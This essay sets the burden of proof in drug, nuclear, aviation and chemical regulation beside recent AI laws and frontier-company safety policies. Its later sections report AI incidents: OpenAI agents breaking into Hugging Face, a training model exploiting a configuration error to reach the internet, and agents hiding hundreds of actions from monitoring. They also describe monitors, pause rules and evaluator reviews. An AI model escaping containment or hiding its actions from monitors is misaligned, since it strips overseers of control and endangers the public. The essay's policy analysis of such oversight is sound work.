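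Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. About a month later she received the application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries. In her memoir, *Autobiographical Reflections*, Kelsey recalls that her supervisors assigned her the application because she was new and they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill.

Companies already had to supply evidence that their drugs were safe. Congress had imposed this duty in 1938, after a medicine made with diethylene glycol killed 107 people, as Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’* recounts. But if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the drug was approved automatically. The company therefore bore the burden of proof only if a reviewer objected in time, and Kelsey understood that on one occasion no reviewer had done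 so.

Kelsey and two colleagues found problems with the application from Merrell, the American company. The chemist caught mistakes in the translations from German. The pharmacologist noted that animals absorbed thalidomide poorly, which made their tolerance of large doses less reassuring. Kelsey found that many of the roughly thirty reports from doctors were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. The FDA told Merrell that the application was incomplete, and Merrell sent more material, which the reviewers also found inadequate.

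In early 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. She wondered what a drug that could damage an adult's nerves within months might do to a fetus over a whole pregnancy. Merrell had studied the drug's use only in late pregnancy. The company offered to add a label warning, and its representative argued that doctors would already have noticed any problem with such a widely used drug. In September, Merrell brought in its own investigators to support the application. They criticised the FDA until someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, and they realised that nobody had the data.

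On 30 November 1961, Merrell's representative told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug because of a possible link with birth defects. Kelsey writes that she was very surprised. She had objected on largely theoretical grounds, because "there was no evidence that it was safe". Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Smithsonian magazine puts the number of infants affected worldwide at 10,000.

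The FDA never approved thalidomide as a sedative, though some people believe that the United States approved the drug and later banned it. The agency's biography *Frances Oldham Kelsey* confirms that it did not reach the American market in the 1960s. Some Americans still took it then, because Merrell had given it to more than 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug. The FDA found 17 affected children in the United States, and traced about ten cases to these supplies and the rest to thalidomide from abroad. The agency first approved the drug in 1998, for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent its use in pregnancy.

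*Frances Oldham Kelsey*, an account by the public broadcaster WETA, accurately describes Kelsey's early position: she thought Merrell had not proved thalidomide safe, not necessarily that it was unsafe. The 1938 law had already made companies responsible for proving safety, though the account suggests that the 1962 drug amendments were the first to do so. The amendments required evidence that a drug works, tightened control over trials, and ended automatic approval, which had allowed a drug onto the market if a reviewer missed a deadline.

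Kelsey's refusal prevented a disaster that she had not predicted. Her first objections were based only on missing evidence, though by the spring of 1961 she also had evidence of one kind of harm. Those first objections would have held back a harmless sleeping pill with equally poor paperwork, and one famous success does not show how often that happens.

### How many barred drugs are dangerous

In *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development*, Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues (2016) followed 640 new drugs and other treatments that entered pivotal trials between 1998 and 2008. Pivotal trials are usually the last and largest before approval, and no company could yet market these products in the United States. By the end of 2015, 344 had failed. Of these, 195 failed mainly because of poor efficacy, 59 because of safety and 74 because of commercial considerations. The researchers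 could not find the reason for the other 16.

The law barred all 640 products when these trials began, but only 59 of them, about 9 per cent, later failed mainly because of safety. Those 59 made up only 17 per cent of all the failures.

Some of the 59 may not have been dangerous either. Of these, 38 had a specific warning sign, such as extra deaths, serious side effects, abnormal laboratory results or cancer in long-term preclinical studies. The other 21 had undisclosed safety problems or needed further safety testing. If a company abandons a drug because the drug needs more testing, that does not show the drug is unsafe.

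On the other hand, 9 per cent may be too low, because Hwang and colleagues recorded only the primary reason for each failure, and a drug that doesn't work can also be dangerous. In one late-stage trial they describe, the melanoma drug elesclomol did not significantly delay the disease, and the trial stopped when more patients died in the group taking it. In an FDA review of 22 late-stage failures, reported by BioPharma Dive, 14 drugs failed on efficacy alone and seven on both efficacy and safety, including torcetrapib, a heart drug that increased the risk of death.

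If a third of the 195 efficacy failures in the larger study were also unsafe, as in the FDA's examples, the number of unsafe drugs would rise from 59 to 124, or about 19 per cent of the total. This estimate is rough because the FDA's examples were not a random sample. Even if all 195 were unsafe, the number would be 254, or 40 per cent. It would exceed half only if most of the commercial and unexplained failures, or many of the approved drugs, were unsafe too. Approved drugs do sometimes prove unsafe. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

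Newer figures rarely separate safety from efficacy. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* cites a figure that attributes 79 per cent of clinical setbacks to problems with safety or efficacy. *Need for NAMs*, a synthesis of research on drug failure, draws on 17 publications about why drugs fail, but their data end in 2016.

*FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (2025), from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, cites an Avalere Health analysis in which 37 per cent of drugs and biological products received a refusal letter in the 2018–2022 review cycle. The FDA sends such a letter when it cannot approve an application in its current form. The reason can be faulty manufacturing as well as doubts about safety or efficacy. The agency published about 200 of these letters in July 2025. All of them concerned products that it had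 since approved, according to RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected*. The letters show that a refusal is often a demand for more work, but because the FDA selected only products it later approved, they can't be used to estimate what share of refused drugs eventually succeed.

All these drugs had passed animal tests, and most had passed smaller human trials, so the percentages would be different for untested compounds. They also can't be applied to superintelligence, which has no comparable set of past cases. But they show that a legal system can bar a whole class of products, for reasons most people accept, when well under half of those products are likely to be dangerous.

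### Testing in stages

Some of the evidence that licensing requires can come only from giving people the drug, so section 355(i) exempts drugs under investigation. A company sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing information and trial design, and may begin the trial after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. The FDA must state its reasons for a hold, such as an unreasonable risk to the participants. Its regulations also allow a hold when the company has supplied too little information to assess that risk.

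A trial can go ahead if the FDA does not respond, but a drug cannot be sold without the FDA's approval. The more lenient rule for trials makes sense because fewer people are exposed and they have agreed to take part. A company typically starts with 20 to 80 people, then tests the drug on a few hundred patients, and finally on several hundred or several thousand. Each stage supplies evidence for the next and limits the number of people harmed if the drug turns out to be unsafe.

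Staged testing works only if the stages are enforced. Kelsey recalls that until the reforms of the early 1960s, a company could begin testing a drug on people without first sending the FDA its safety information. The FDA believed that thirty or forty investigators had thalidomide, but Merrell's salesmen had distributed it to over 1,000 doctors and told some of them not to bother much about keeping records. After the reforms, companies had to submit their evidence before testing a drug on people, name their investigators and report alarming side effects immediately, and doctors had to obtain patients' consent.

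Nuclear regulators have also split approval into stages. In 1961, the Supreme Court allowed the construction of a reactor near Detroit before the regulator had settled whether it would be safe, because the operating licence would later require a full safety finding. Two dissenting justices objected that the regulator would find it hard to refuse that licence once the company had spent millions. The reactor received its licence. It partly melted down in 1966 but released no dangerous amount of radiation.

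Drug trials can be small because one participant's bad reaction does not spread to people who never took the drug. They are a poor model for testing a superintelligence, which might do as much damage if it escaped from a small trial as from a large one. Developers would need another way to limit the harm from the first system capable of escaping.

### Reactors and aircraft

Reactor builders and aircraft manufacturers must also satisfy a regulator before they can operate or sell their products, but the wording of the standard differs. Under 10 CFR 50.57, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission may issue an operating licence only if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the reactor can run without endangering public health and safety. In a 2009 dispute over renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the Commission declined to equate "reasonable assurance" with 95 per cent confidence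 or any other percentage. It said the finding rests on sound technical judgement and compliance with its regulations.

The Commission has targets of less than a one-in-10,000 risk of core damage per reactor-year and less than a one-in-a-million risk of a large radioactive release. Its staff use these as benchmarks when they assess a design or consider a new rule. The targets come from the safety goals in the Commission's 1986 policy statement and from later guidance. An operating reactor that misses the core-damage target does not automatically break the law, and meeting it does not by itself earn a licence. People often mistake the targets for law, and *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) says the Commission requires operators to demonstrate that they meet them.

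Engineers estimate the risk of core damage by listing events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power, and working out how likely the safeguards are to fail. They can't measure the risk directly because, by the 3/*n* bound in the previous section, showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000, and at least five have melted down, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 4,000 reactor-years, well above the American target, although only the Three Mile Island reactor had an American licence.

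For airliners, 14 CFR 25.1309 requires any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", and since 2024 it has also forbidden designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. The familiar figure of one in a billion per flight-hour appears in guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), not in the regulation. It is based on the past record of airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with about a tenth of these caused by failures of aircraft systems. To do no worse, a new design could have at most one accident per 10 million hours from all its system failures combined. Engineers assumed about 100 potentially catastrophic types of failure per aircraft, which left one in a billion for each.

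A manufacturer meets the standard mainly by analysis. Its engineers list the possible failures, estimate how often each component breaks, and calculate how often the breakdowns would combine to cause a catastrophe. For software, they follow a development process that is stricter when an error would have more serious consequences, instead of calculating a failure rate. Measuring the rate of catastrophes directly would take too long, because even 1,000 airliners in regular service would need about 1,000 years to fly the necessary 3 billion hours.

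### Whether the certificates measure anything

John Downer, a sociologist who studies aviation and nuclear safety, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that such certificates rest on judgement and service history, even though they look like measurements. A test resembles real flight only in some ways, and engineers have to judge which differences matter. A calculation includes only the failures that somebody thought of, and effectively gives any other failure a probability of zero.

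The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, passed a fatigue test but was not safe. Engineers pressurized a section of the fuselage thousands of times, and it lasted far longer than the aircraft would need to. But they had earlier subjected the same section to much higher pressure, which happened to make the metal more resistant to fatigue. The Comets that carried passengers had not had this treatment, and two of them broke up in the air in 1954.

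Downer accepts that modern airliners are extraordinarily safe and attributes this to the industry's long experience. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly them for millions of hours, and investigators study each crash so that engineers can correct the cause. By the time a regulator certifies a new model, most of the unexpected failures have already occurred in earlier ones. Nuclear reactors are fewer and their designs vary more, so Downer thinks similar calculations deserve much less trust for reactors.

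One reply is that judgement can be disciplined, because engineers have to write down their assumptions, and colleagues and regulators can challenge them. Many of the inputs, such as the failure rate of a pump, are measurements. The safety record of airlines is also relevant. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. This doesn't confirm the figure for any particular failure, but it is good evidence that the combination of certification, experience and correction works.

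Downer could accept all of this, since his main point is that certification would not justify so much confidence without the experience. This seems right, and the Boeing 737 MAX supports it. Earlier 737s had been flying for decades, but that experience was little help in judging the MAX's new software, which could push the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

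A superintelligence would be at least as novel as the Comet was, with no close predecessor of similar ability. Engineers studied the wreckage of the Comets and built better aircraft, but a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence might leave no one able to do the same.

### Laws that make the regulator show harm

For other products, the law puts the burden of proof on the government. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, companies can sell vitamins and herbal products without approval. To remove one as unsafe, the FDA generally has to show that it presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury", and the government bears the burden of proof on every element.

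Proving that a supplement is unsafe can take years. In 1997 the FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant that people took to lose weight. It banned ephedra in 2004, after receiving many reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. A manufacturer sued, and in 2005 a federal judge in Utah ruled that the agency had not proved low doses to be dangerous. An appeals court reversed the ruling the next year. The shortage of evidence about low doses helped the manufacturer in the trial court, but under section 355(d) it would have been a reason to keep a drug off the market.

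The Supreme Court considered a similar question about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration lowered the limit on workers' exposure from 10 parts per million to 1. Most of the evidence concerned higher exposures, but the agency reasoned that nobody had established a safe level, so the limit should be as low as feasible. In 1980, the Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, concluded that the agency first had to show that exposure at the old limit "more likely than not" posed a significant risk.

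This test was less demanding than it sounds, because the agency had to show only that a significant risk was more likely than not to exist. Stevens thought that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. So although the agency bore the burden of proof, it could act if it was 51 per cent confident that the risk to a worker was as high as one in 1,000, without showing that the hazard would probably kill any given worker.

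Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the ruling left workers exposed when scientists could not yet measure the risk. The agency later produced a numerical risk assessment and set the limit at 1 part per million in 1987. Benzene was just as dangerous in the meantime, but the agency had not yet met its burden of proof.

American law on new industrial chemicals falls between these positions. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a manufacturer had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency and could generally start production 90 days later if the agency did nothing. Since amendments in 2016, the agency must make a finding about the chemical's risk before production starts. Production can begin if the agency finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. If it finds that the chemical does present such a risk, the agency must restrict or ban the chemical.

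The amendments treat missing information as a separate finding. If the agency has too little information for a reasoned evaluation, it must issue an order that protects against unreasonable risk. The order can forbid production until the company does more tests, or allow it in limited quantities or with protective equipment. For chemicals already on the market, however, the agency normally has to find an unreasonable risk before it can restrict them.

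### What decides where the burden falls

Who has to supply the evidence depends most consistently on whether a product is new. Developers usually have to supply it for new drugs, reactors, aircraft designs and chemicals, while regulators usually have to show harm from products already in use. The supplement law also distinguishes new ingredients from established ones. For most ingredients first sold after 15 October 1994, a company must send the FDA evidence of safety 75 days before sale, and the agency can act against the ingredient if the information does not provide reasonable assurance of safety.

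Regulators have good reasons to treat new products more strictly than established ones. Few people depend on a new product yet, so delaying it does less harm than removing an established one would. Nobody has much experience of its effects, and the developer is usually best placed to test it. These reasons are weaker when people urgently need the product, which is why the FDA judges drugs for deadly diseases differently.

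The likelihood of danger is a much poorer guide to who bears the burden of proof. Benzene was known to cause leukaemia, but the regulator still had to show a significant risk at the existing limit. Drug makers have to demonstrate safety even though most late-stage drugs are probably not dangerous. The burden can even differ for a single substance. Red yeast rice contains a compound chemically identical to lovastatin, a prescription drug for high cholesterol. A company sold a red yeast rice product called Cholestin as a supplement until the FDA insisted that it was a drug and needed approval, although it was no more dangerous than before.

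Politics also matters. Congress passed the 1938 drug law after a mass poisoning and the 1962 amendments after thalidomide, but it passed the supplement law after manufacturers and their customers campaigned against stricter regulation.

Licensing still depends on some view about possible harm. A furniture maker does not need a licence for each new chair, even though nobody has shown a regulator that the chair is safe. Legislators require licences when they think that some products of a given kind could do serious harm, and that acting after the harm appears would be too late. Someone who wants to license superintelligence therefore has to argue both that nobody can show it to be safe and that it could plausibly do such harm, but not that catastrophe is more likely than not.

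## Where AI laws and company rules act on missing assurance

California, New York and the European Union do not require AI developers to get a regulator's approval before training or releasing a model. Developers judge the safety of their own systems, and the rules differ on what they must do if they can't tell whether a system is safe. Under their own policies, some companies also add safeguards once they can no longer rule out that a model has a dangerous ability.

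### California's move from proof to disclosure

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. The final version applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. Legislators changed the safety standard twice before passing the bill.

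| Version | What the developer had to establish | If the developer could not tell whether the model was dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | A "positive safety determination": that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of the model having, or coming close to having, a hazardous capability | It could train the model, but under extra duties that included cybersecurity, a means of shutdown and testing before release |
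| July 2024 | "Reasonable assurance" that a developer following its safety protocol would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | It could not write a valid protocol, so on a literal reading it could not begin training |
| August 2024 | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model | It could go ahead if it had taken reasonable care |

American nuclear licensing also uses the phrase "reasonable assurance." Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, concerns the developer's conduct. A developer who runs every test a careful company would run and gets ambiguous results has taken reasonable care but has no reasonable assurance. The change to reasonable care also made the bill harder to enforce, because the attorney general would have had to show that the developer was careless, not just that its evidence was inadequate.

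Some critics of the earlier wording said that no developer could give such an assurance about a general-purpose model, because other people can adapt it to new uses. If they are right, the assurance claim is true of these models. The critics took this as a reason to drop the requirement, which they expected to block harmless models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by cost and size and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. The law, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides whether a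 model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law sets no safety standard.

A developer with no good evidence that its model is safe can therefore still release it. It must publish a summary of its risk assessment, keep the promises in its own framework, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company that promises to hold back every model it cannot show to be safe takes on a legal risk that a company with a vaguer framework avoids. Publishing frameworks is still useful because outsiders can compare them and see when a company weakens one.

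States can also go to court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over past incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general as saying that a July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Florida's attorney general asked for something closer to licensing. According to the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he sought an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. But the state has to justify such an order to the court, whereas a licensing law would require the company to justify going ahead.

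New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way to California's bill. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even that prohibition would have required evidence that the risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The final text, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the prohibition and largely follows SB 53.

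In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs groups these two laws with Illinois's SB 315 and urges other states to converge on the same safeguards. Beyond disclosure, he wants developers to be required to monitor models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that violates human intent or set boundaries, and to "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". That would put the burden of proof on developers, but only for their safeguards.

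### Risk acceptance in the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to making missing assurance decisive. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A company that signs the chapter must identify its model's systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable.

To make that decision, the company defines risk tiers in advance. Measure 4.1 of the Code, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires measurable tiers defined in terms of the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin for what it may have missed, such as abilities that the tests failed to bring out or that later improvements could add.

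Under Measure 4.2, the company may go ahead with development, release or use only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risks, restrict or withhold the model if necessary, and then reassess the risks. An inconclusive assessment therefore has the same effect as a bad one, just as the FDA must refuse a drug whether the results show danger or merely fail to show safety. The main difference from drug approval is that the company sets the criteria and judges the risks itself. It sends a report to the Commission's AI Office but does not have to wait for approval.

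OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the Code. OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it may approve one if the risk falls within them after allowing for safety margins. It promises to document why the risk is acceptable and when that justification might no longer hold. But OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which an outsider would find hard to check. The tiers are also least settled for loss of control, the risk most relevant to superintelligence. OpenAI calls those tiers exploratory, except the ones for AI self-improvement.

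The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU AI Act legally requires the providers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while other companies, such as Meta, which declined to sign, have to show it another way. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

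The Commission can do less than the FDA when evidence is missing. If a company's documents don't show whether it complies, the Commission can evaluate the model, and it can require safeguards if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. So a company that merely cannot show that its model is safe faces an investigation first, although the Commission could also fine it for failing to assess its risks properly.

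### The "cannot rule out" rule

Most company policies rely on capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Tests often don't establish whether a model has such an ability. OpenAI writes that in such cases it has treated models as having crossed the threshold, "even in the absence of direct evidence" that they had.

Test results are often inconclusive because many tests are much better at ruling out an ability than at confirming it. A model that cannot answer basic questions about laboratory procedures is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, but a model that answers them all may still be unable to, because guiding a novice takes more than knowing the answers. As models improve, they begin to pass such tests, and the developer loses its evidence that the ability is absent before it has good evidence that it is present.

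Anthropic's policy required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial of Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to the model scored 63 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for those with only the internet. In May 2025, Anthropic said that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the policy's threshold, but that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. It therefore released Opus 4 with tighter security against theft of the model and with filters aimed at weapons-related requests. The policy did not require these safeguards for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day.

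OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It rated the system "High" for biological and chemical risk, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that in December the company was planning as though its new models could pose a high risk. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, as High for cybersecurity as a precaution.

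Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the next level, Critical, it must also do so during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. The precautionary rule therefore affected internal work as well as deployment. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused internal work on the model until that work met stricter security controls.

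On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had confirmed that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. For 25 days, the controls had been based on missing assurance alone, and in this case the feared ability turned out to be real. OpenAI still released Astra that month, with stronger safeguards, because a dangerous ability is only one factor in deciding whether to release a model.

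OpenAI applies the same rule on a much smaller scale inside its research systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated monitors that raise an alert when a model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

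Such a rule will produce many false alarms if it works as intended. Suppose a company adds safeguards unless it is 95 per cent sure that a model lacks an ability. It will then add them to models with a one-in-ten chance of having the ability, and nine in ten of those models will not need them. This can be sensible if the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. Because of the false alarms, a precautionary rating is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, and "we cannot rule it out" should not be read as a forecast that the model has the ability.

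Not every company follows this rule. Amazon promises safeguards when "evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a critical threshold, according to the policy excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Read literally, this requires a finding that the threshold was crossed, so a model like Claude Opus 4 could have gone without the extra protection.

The rule would put a superintelligence in the strictest tier from the start, because no test could exclude dangerous abilities in a system that greatly outperforms people. It would not settle whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control already describes a system so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably determine whether it is evading human control. The developer of such a system would need some other reason to trust it. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group recommends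 safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

### How much the company policies commit to

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and for halting development in eight. Some of these conditions apply only if the company finds that a model is dangerous. Meta, for example, says it will stop development if it judges that a model has reached its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk.

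Anthropic's policy used to contain one of the firmest commitments, which was to pause if a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. That argument has some force for a single company, though it doesn't show that the models are safe. Each of the leading companies can also make it about the others, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

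Another reason Anthropic gave, which bears on the "cannot rule out" rule, was that its tests had often not supported a strong argument that a model's risk was either low or high. It had taken precautions anyway, but the uncertainty gave it only a weak case for persuading the rest of the industry or governments to act. A company can act on missing assurance about its own models, but it seems to find it much harder to convince a competitor to do the same, because the competitor can reply that nobody has shown any danger.

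Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI made the most detailed comparison of these policies. They drew 65 weighted criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. They scored each of the twelve policies on every criterion from 0 (no mention) to 100 per cent. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm promise. At least two other researchers reviewed each score.

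The median total was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent for the policy it had before the February change. OpenAI followed with 33, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science. The weakest area was analysing and evaluating risk, where even the best existing practices combined would score only 39 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, which a developer must do before it can claim assurance.

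Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies promise in their policies, so a low score does not mean that a company's models are dangerous, or even that its practices are poor. They acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down, and mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the accompanying report it had promised. They also call their benchmark aspirational, because AI risk management is young. Small differences between companies mean little, because the scores reflect whether a process is present and not how good it is, the boundaries between scores require judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the policy of G42, which came third. The finding that the policies leave companies wide discretion is more secure, because anyone can check it against the wording.

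OpenAI words its "cannot rule out" rule loosely. The company writes that it "has treated" doubtful models as past a threshold, which describes what it did before but doesn't promise that it will do so again. Its statement on halting is also loose. In September 2026, Lehane wrote that the company would slow or stop systems that it "cannot sufficiently safeguard", but only when going ahead would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". If OpenAI could not tell how large the risk was, it could read that sentence as requiring it to slow or stop, or as allowing it to go ahead.

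### Safety cases before training

OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026, eight days after a research model in training had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards success. Developers use it to teach models to work on their own for long periods. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

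The proposal matters because most existing rules concentrate on release, but a model that can break out of its test environment may do harm earlier, during training. Requiring evidence at that stage resembles the rule that a drug company must submit safety data before it tests a drug on people.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes the guidelines in full. The training team's case has to cover how the training avoids encouraging bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk independently, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff leave a priority alert unanswered for too long, the run pauses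 automatically. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, a plan to pause all the affected training takes effect.

The individual veto allows missing assurance to stop a run, since one unconvinced reviewer is enough and nobody has to show that the run would cause harm. But all the reviewers named are executives of the company that wants to train the model, which is an obvious weakness. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and not the use of models inside the company or their release. thezvi welcomed the guidelines as far better than current practice, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worried about relying on a list of known problems.

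OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after the escape. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the halt lasted 11 days, and the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, three days after the guidelines appeared. During the halt, OpenAI cut the training systems off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The test was serious, but a search that keeps finding flaws suggests that others remain. Later in October, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, disclosed that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified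 the repairs.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It cites GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back that autumn, as an example of the resulting delays. On oversight, it says only that the internal advisory group "may" review these decisions. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework. The new version might turn such practices into standing commitments, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

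Outsiders have begun to check some of the evidence. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, whose work it says will complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will examine claims that a safety case for training would need, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi considers the evaluators well chosen but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

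Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. The first level would depend on whether people could still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist admits that such scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

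## What a forecast of catastrophe needs beyond missing assurance

The best-known forecast of catastrophe comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On the book's website, they answer "No" to the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?", although readers could easily take them to mean that nobody should build a superintelligence until somebody proves it safe.

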